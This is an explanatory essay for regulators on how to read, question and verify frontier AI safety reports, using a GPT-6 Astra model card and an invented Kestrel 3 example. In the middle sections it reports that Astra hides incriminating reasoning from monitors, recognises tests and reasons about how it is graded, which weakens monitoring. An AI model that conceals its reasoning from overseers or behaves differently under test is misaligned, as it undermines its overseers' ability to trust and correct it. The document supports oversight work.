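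> We have insufficient evidence to say whether this model would help a novice make a known biological weapon. It scored above our thresholds on three of four question sets, but nobody has tested it in a laboratory trial. Until we know more, we apply the safeguards we would use if it had the capability. Two of nine reviewers think the results already show that it does, and their reasons are in Appendix B. This finding expires on 1 April 2027, or when a more capable version is released.

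An official who copies only the first line will still copy the uncertainty.

### When weak evidence is enough

Officials can fairly reply that refusing to conclude is also a decision, because the default rule then determines whether the model is released. In the EU, a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval, so a finding of "insufficient evidence" will usually mean that the release goes ahead. The same finding would block the release in a system that required permission first, as British nuclear regulation does. Evaluators who think they are staying neutral should therefore check which outcome an inconclusive finding favours, and tell the reader.

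The reply does not justify exaggerating the evidence. An author can recommend an action firmly while admitting uncertainty about the facts: "We have low confidence that this model could help a novice make a weapon. We recommend the stronger safeguards anyway, because their burden is small compared with the harm." In the earlier calculation, with a harm of 100 and a safeguard burden of 5, a 10% probability gives an expected harm of 10, which is enough to justify the safeguards without inflating the probability to 60%.

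A firm recommendation on weak evidence is easiest to defend when a mistake would be easy to reverse. If OpenAI had concluded in September that Astra was not Critical after all, it would have lost a few weeks of some internal work. Acting early also makes sense when better evidence will arrive too late, as often happens with laboratory trials, or when the possible harm is much larger than the burden of preventing it.

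False alarms still do harm. Karnofsky worries that a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would mostly seem to be "crying wolf", and people might then ignore a later, better-supported warning. Evaluators can reduce that risk by stating how likely they think the danger is. If they give a 10% probability and the danger turns out not to be real, they have not necessarily made a mistake. Over many such warnings, a regulator can check whether about one in ten was right.

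Weak evidence can occasionally justify a release as well. If a model finds software flaws that attackers could soon find by other means, keeping it from defenders also leaves people at risk. An evaluator could reasonably support giving it to a small group of trusted users before testing is complete, because the developer can monitor their use and withdraw access. The case for publishing the model's weights is much weaker, since nobody can take them back if the remaining tests reveal a danger.

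## Read and test a finished report

An official can't check every number in a 200-page report and doesn't need to, because the decision usually depends on a few sentences. Six checks, made in order, help to find and test those sentences.

### Six checks, in order

The official should first copy, word for word, the claim that matters for the decision. If the summary and the chapter word it differently, as they did for Astra's biology designation, the official should copy both versions. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, a checklist for public safety documents, is a good guide to what to look for. A strong claim names its object and scope, the threat, the evidence, the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining uncertainty and the process that led to the release decision. "The model is safe to deploy" is a weak claim because it includes almost none of these. If no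 later event could prove the claim wrong, the official should ask the company what it means before reading further.

The next check is which version of the model the company tested, and whether people can use that version. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes how companies handled this differently with earlier models. Anthropic reported the dangerous abilities of Claude 3 and 3.5 using "low-refusal" versions, a term it didn't clearly define, while Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. Readers therefore couldn't compare the two sets of results directly. A bad answer today would be "we tested a representative pre-release version", with no account of the training, tools or safeguards that the company added afterwards.

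An official should next look for the result that fits the conclusion worst. It may be in an appendix, in an outside evaluator's section or only a few paragraphs away. In the summary of the Astra card, OpenAI writes that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Two points later, OpenAI writes that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags came from a monitor that reads this reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI has other evidence for its claim, which may well be right, but an official should ask what information the flagging system had access to.

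A report with no contrary results is also a bad sign. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the developer's own. The official can ask the company which tests it ran but left out.

The fourth check is to find the assumption that would reverse the conclusion if it were false. The report might assume that attackers have small budgets, that a filter works, or that the model behaves the same way outside the test. The last assumption is often doubtful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. If the company relies on an outside evaluator who found nothing, the conclusion may depend on how thoroughly that evaluator could test the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn in *Expanding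 External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

A useful answer would be "we would no longer call the risk low if the model completed the attack once with 100 million tokens". "No test can capture every real-world condition" is a bad answer because it is true of every report.

Fifth, the official should ask what the company removed and whether the missing text counts for or against the claim. Officials at the AI Office normally receive the Model Report without redactions, so they need this check mainly for public documents and outside evaluators' reports. Some gaps aren't visible to the reader. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that METR's Frontier Risk Report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. "We removed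 commercially sensitive material" is a bad answer. It would be better for the company to state where each gap is and what it covers, and to have someone outside the company confirm that the hidden text wouldn't change the conclusion.

Last, the official should compare the new report with the previous one and look for changed ratings, changed thresholds and dropped tests. A company may have a good reason to drop a test, such as saturation, but it should say what replaced it. If the model has become much more capable, "Our assessment is unchanged" is a bad answer unless the company explains what offset the added capability.

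### How the GPT-6 Astra card changed in a month

A company can revise a report after publishing it, so earlier versions of the same report matter as well as the previous report. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, and the card's change log lists revisions on 9, 22 and 29 September.

The most important revision, on 9 September, concerned the tests of alignment, meaning how well the model follows its developer's intentions. OpenAI added that finding no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside the failures that remained, the signs that Astra recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. It also said which tests it had built after training. The timing matters because a model may do well on tests that resemble its training and still behave badly elsewhere.

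The log lists no change to any alignment score that day, but the conclusions a careful reader could draw from the scores changed. Suppose an official read the card on 4 September and told a minister that OpenAI's tests showed Astra to be reliable. Six days after publication, the card included a warning against that reading, but the minister might not have heard about it.

OpenAI also revised its section on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. It now stresses that it can measure this only when the model writes the reasoning down. OpenAI removed a comparison chart from the section to avoid confusion, so any briefing that included the chart now had a figure that was no longer in the source.

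On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. It also said that it had updated some of the alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Astra therefore has two sets of results on tests with similar names.

OpenAI warns that the figures it gives for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. An official who wants to know how much Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore use the Sol figures in the Astra card, even if Sol's own card gives different ones.

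OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a public log of its revisions, since a company could make the same changes silently. But the log contains only descriptions of the changes, not the old text, so an official should save a copy of any report on the day they read it and put that date in the briefing.

### The checks applied to an invented paragraph

The following paragraph, its company and its model are invented.

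> Kestrel 3 gives attackers no meaningful help with cyberattacks. A pre-release version failed all 20 attempts to take over our simulated corporate network, with up to 10 million tokens per attempt. It completed 14 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 9 for Kestrel 2. An outside evaluator saw partial success on some specialised tasks, but we have removed the details for security reasons. We rate the risk as low, as in our March report.

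This is better than a lot of real reporting, because the company gives the number of attempts, the budget and a comparison. But the official would still have to write to the company to ask for more information.

| Check | What the paragraph gives | Question to send back |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "No meaningful help", for any attacker and any attack | How much help would you call meaningful, and for whom? Did you test whether the model helps a skilled person with a single step? |
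| Version | "A pre-release version" | How does the released version differ in training, tools and safeguards? Which results come from the released version? |
| Contrary result | 14 steps, up from 9, and an outside evaluator's partial success | Please send the evaluator's full report. Does the evaluator agree with your rating? |
| Assumption | Attackers will use no more than 10 million tokens | Was performance still rising at the limit? What happens at 30 million and 100 million? |
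| Redaction | Details of the specialised tasks | Which tasks did the model partly complete? Can our staff read the details under secure conditions? |
| Change | The rating is "low", as in March | The model got more than 50% further than its predecessor. Why did the rating stay the same, and what result would have raised it? |

The question about tokens is the most urgent. In AISI's own simulation of a corporate attack, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so even a very capable model might fail all 20 attempts with a budget of 10 million. Until the company replies, the official can rely on a much narrower claim: "A pre-release version of Kestrel 3 did not complete the simulated attack in 20 attempts, with up to 10 million tokens each."

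The redaction also matters because the company removed the details of the only outside result it mentions, and that result counts against its claim. The company may have a good security reason, but the official can't assume the missing details are harmless.

The official should read the company's replies as carefully as the report. If the company answers that "10 million tokens is representative of typical use", the official should ask again, because the answer describes customers and the claim is about attackers. If the company instead runs the test at 100 million tokens and the model succeeds twice in 20 attempts, the claim of "no meaningful help" becomes very hard to defend. The risk could still be low if strong safeguards keep attackers from using the ability, but the company would have to argue this and provide evidence for the safeguards.

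### What companies do about adverse findings

Sometimes the contrary result comes from an outsider's published report, and the official wants to know what the company did about it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public answers to that question. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

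The researchers then kept only findings that were adverse and empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate.

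The 86% figure refers to 179 of the 1,120 findings. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. It would therefore be wrong to report the figure as "companies ignore 86% of safety findings". The table applies this definition of a response to invented cases.

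| What the company does | Does it count as a documented response? |
|---|---|
| Fixes the problem and tells only the evaluator | No, because the public has no record of it |
| Announces a fix without mentioning the finding | No, because nothing connects the two |
| Writes that it takes the finding seriously and is investigating | No, because it names no specific measure |
| Names the finding and describes a new safeguard that fits the risk | Yes |
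| Does the same, but the safeguard later turns out not to work | Probably yes, because the definition concerns what the company documented |

The first two companies acted, but their findings would still be counted among the 154. Security teams often have reasons to fix a weakness quietly, because a detailed announcement can help attackers find similar ones. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154, the share of findings with some response would be 57% instead of 14%. The study can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

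Researchers who study other companies' public documents have the same difficulty. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, acknowledges that it probably underestimates what they do, even though its researchers emailed the companies to confirm that the documents were the right ones. It suggests using surveys and interviews to find unpublished practices, and incident reports or enforcement actions as independent evidence.

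The Belfer Center study does support the narrower conclusion that Casper and his co-authors state: there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way others can attribute and verify. Governments don't have an impressive record either. The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

An official with legal powers to demand information can find out what happened in the other cases. For each serious finding about a model from outside the company, the official can ask when the company learned of it, what the company changed, and who confirmed that the change worked. A company that replies only "We addressed this internally" has not answered any of these questions.

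### A public list of judgement calls

Some of the questions about Kestrel 3 concern choices that no experiment could settle, such as how much help counts as "meaningful". Martino Lena wants the AI Office to ask every company about such choices in the same way. Under her proposal, the next revision of the Code would include a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, that lists the points in a model's life where a company has to make a value judgement. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Companies would place their decisions on the list and explain the principles behind them, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide.

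One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to release Astra although monitoring its reasoning had become less reliable. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it wouldn't accept a further loss of reliability in monitoring. Martino Lena argues that better science wouldn't by itself settle whether this was acceptable. If reports had a standard entry such as "How much loss of monitoring would stop a release?", OpenAI's answer would be on record when its next model arrived, and officials could compare it with other companies' answers.

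The list would work well for choices that people already recognise. For example, OpenAI and SecureBio score refusals differently, and an official who saw the two methods side by side would know not to compare the scores directly.

Listing value judgements in advance would be less useful for choices that nobody has noticed. The lowest option in Anthropic's staff survey covered both a 1% chance and a 40% chance, which METR discovered only by examining the questions. It is hard to imagine anyone listing that option as a value judgement beforehand. Many choices are also both technical and moral. For example, a token budget depends partly on what the test software can handle and partly on which attackers the company thinks it should worry about.

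A company could also disclose a poor choice and carry on. Martino Lena accepts that the list wouldn't set standards, and says its purpose is to make choices visible so that others can challenge them. The list seems worth trying for that purpose, and it would take little work to start because the Office could build the first version from public documents.

### California's "trust but verify"

Officials in California are still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them,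 and public bodies check the companies' claims.

Singer and colleagues identify choices that California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters to anyone reading a report, because a company whose framework requires only "appropriate testing" can truthfully write that it followed the framework after doing very little.

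Trust is easier to set up in this arrangement than verification. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system and better information about serious incidents.

On 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report appeared, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 and AB 1405, the two 2025 bills on outside review, have become law, according to the same article.

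Independent checks are difficult in practice because the same small group of experts advises governments, works for developers and reads the reports. Since the Carnegie report was finished, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence that anyone slanted the text, but they show why rules about conflicts of interest will matter a great deal.

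### The British proposal for a regulator

The UK has the opposite problem, because AISI has the expertise to test models but no legal power to require testing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release. The MPs note that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when AISI and a company reach different conclusions about a model.

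A House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and prohibit a release. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

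These powers would help with several of the six checks. A right of access could have let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The duty to reassess a changed system would make it harder for a company to rely on tests of an old version. The committee also divides the work sensibly. AISI would supply the technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the result. AISI's testers would then have less reason to worry about a finding's consequences while writing it up.

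But AISI currently gets access partly because companies want its help. If its findings could lead a regulator to block a release, some companies would probably be less willing to cooperate, so Parliament would need to create the right of access at the same time as the regulator. The law would also have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, most of the firms building the most advanced models are headquartered in the US and China. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't stop a company from training one abroad or recall weights that people had already downloaded.

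Ministers would also have to define unacceptable harm, the first gap on the committee's list. Until they do, a developer told to substantiate its claim that a risk is acceptable could still choose the standard. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has so far asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Because this is a request, the decision stays with the companies.

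### Cost, secrecy and form-filling

All three proposals would give officials more to read, and that work would need funding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed public reports at least every three months, but concedes that these may take more work to prepare and review than summaries. A regulator with five technical staff couldn't run all six checks on every claim in every update. It could run them on the claims that a release depends on, compare the rest with the previous version, and check a few other passages at random so that companies can't predict what will go unchecked. Smaller developers would find the paperwork harder to afford, which is a reason to tie the duties to how dangerous a model might be.

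Confidentiality is a more serious objection, because a detailed report can expose weaknesses as well as trade secrets. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the company and the oversight body, and giving the public a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. This seems a reasonable compromise if the oversight body is competent. The public would still have to trust that the short statement matched the full report, so someone outside the company should confirm that it does. The arrangement would also fail if the company could block the statement, as some exit clauses in current agreements allow.

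A standard form creates a different danger, because authors may learn to fill it in without thinking. This happened with the Nimrod's safety case, which had plenty of headings. A company could answer a question about remaining uncertainty with "our tests may not reflect all conditions of use" and never mention the one condition that worries its engineers. The forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* goes further, arguing that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. That can happen if officials treat a completed form as permission and leave critics to find the danger. It is less likely if an uninformative answer counts as a failure to support the claim, as it would under the committee's proposed duty to substantiate.

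Officials can often spot form-filling by comparing reports. If a company describes the uncertainties of two very different models in identical words, it probably hasn't thought about the second model's. Officials can then ask a question that isn't on the form, such as which result most surprised the people who ran the tests.
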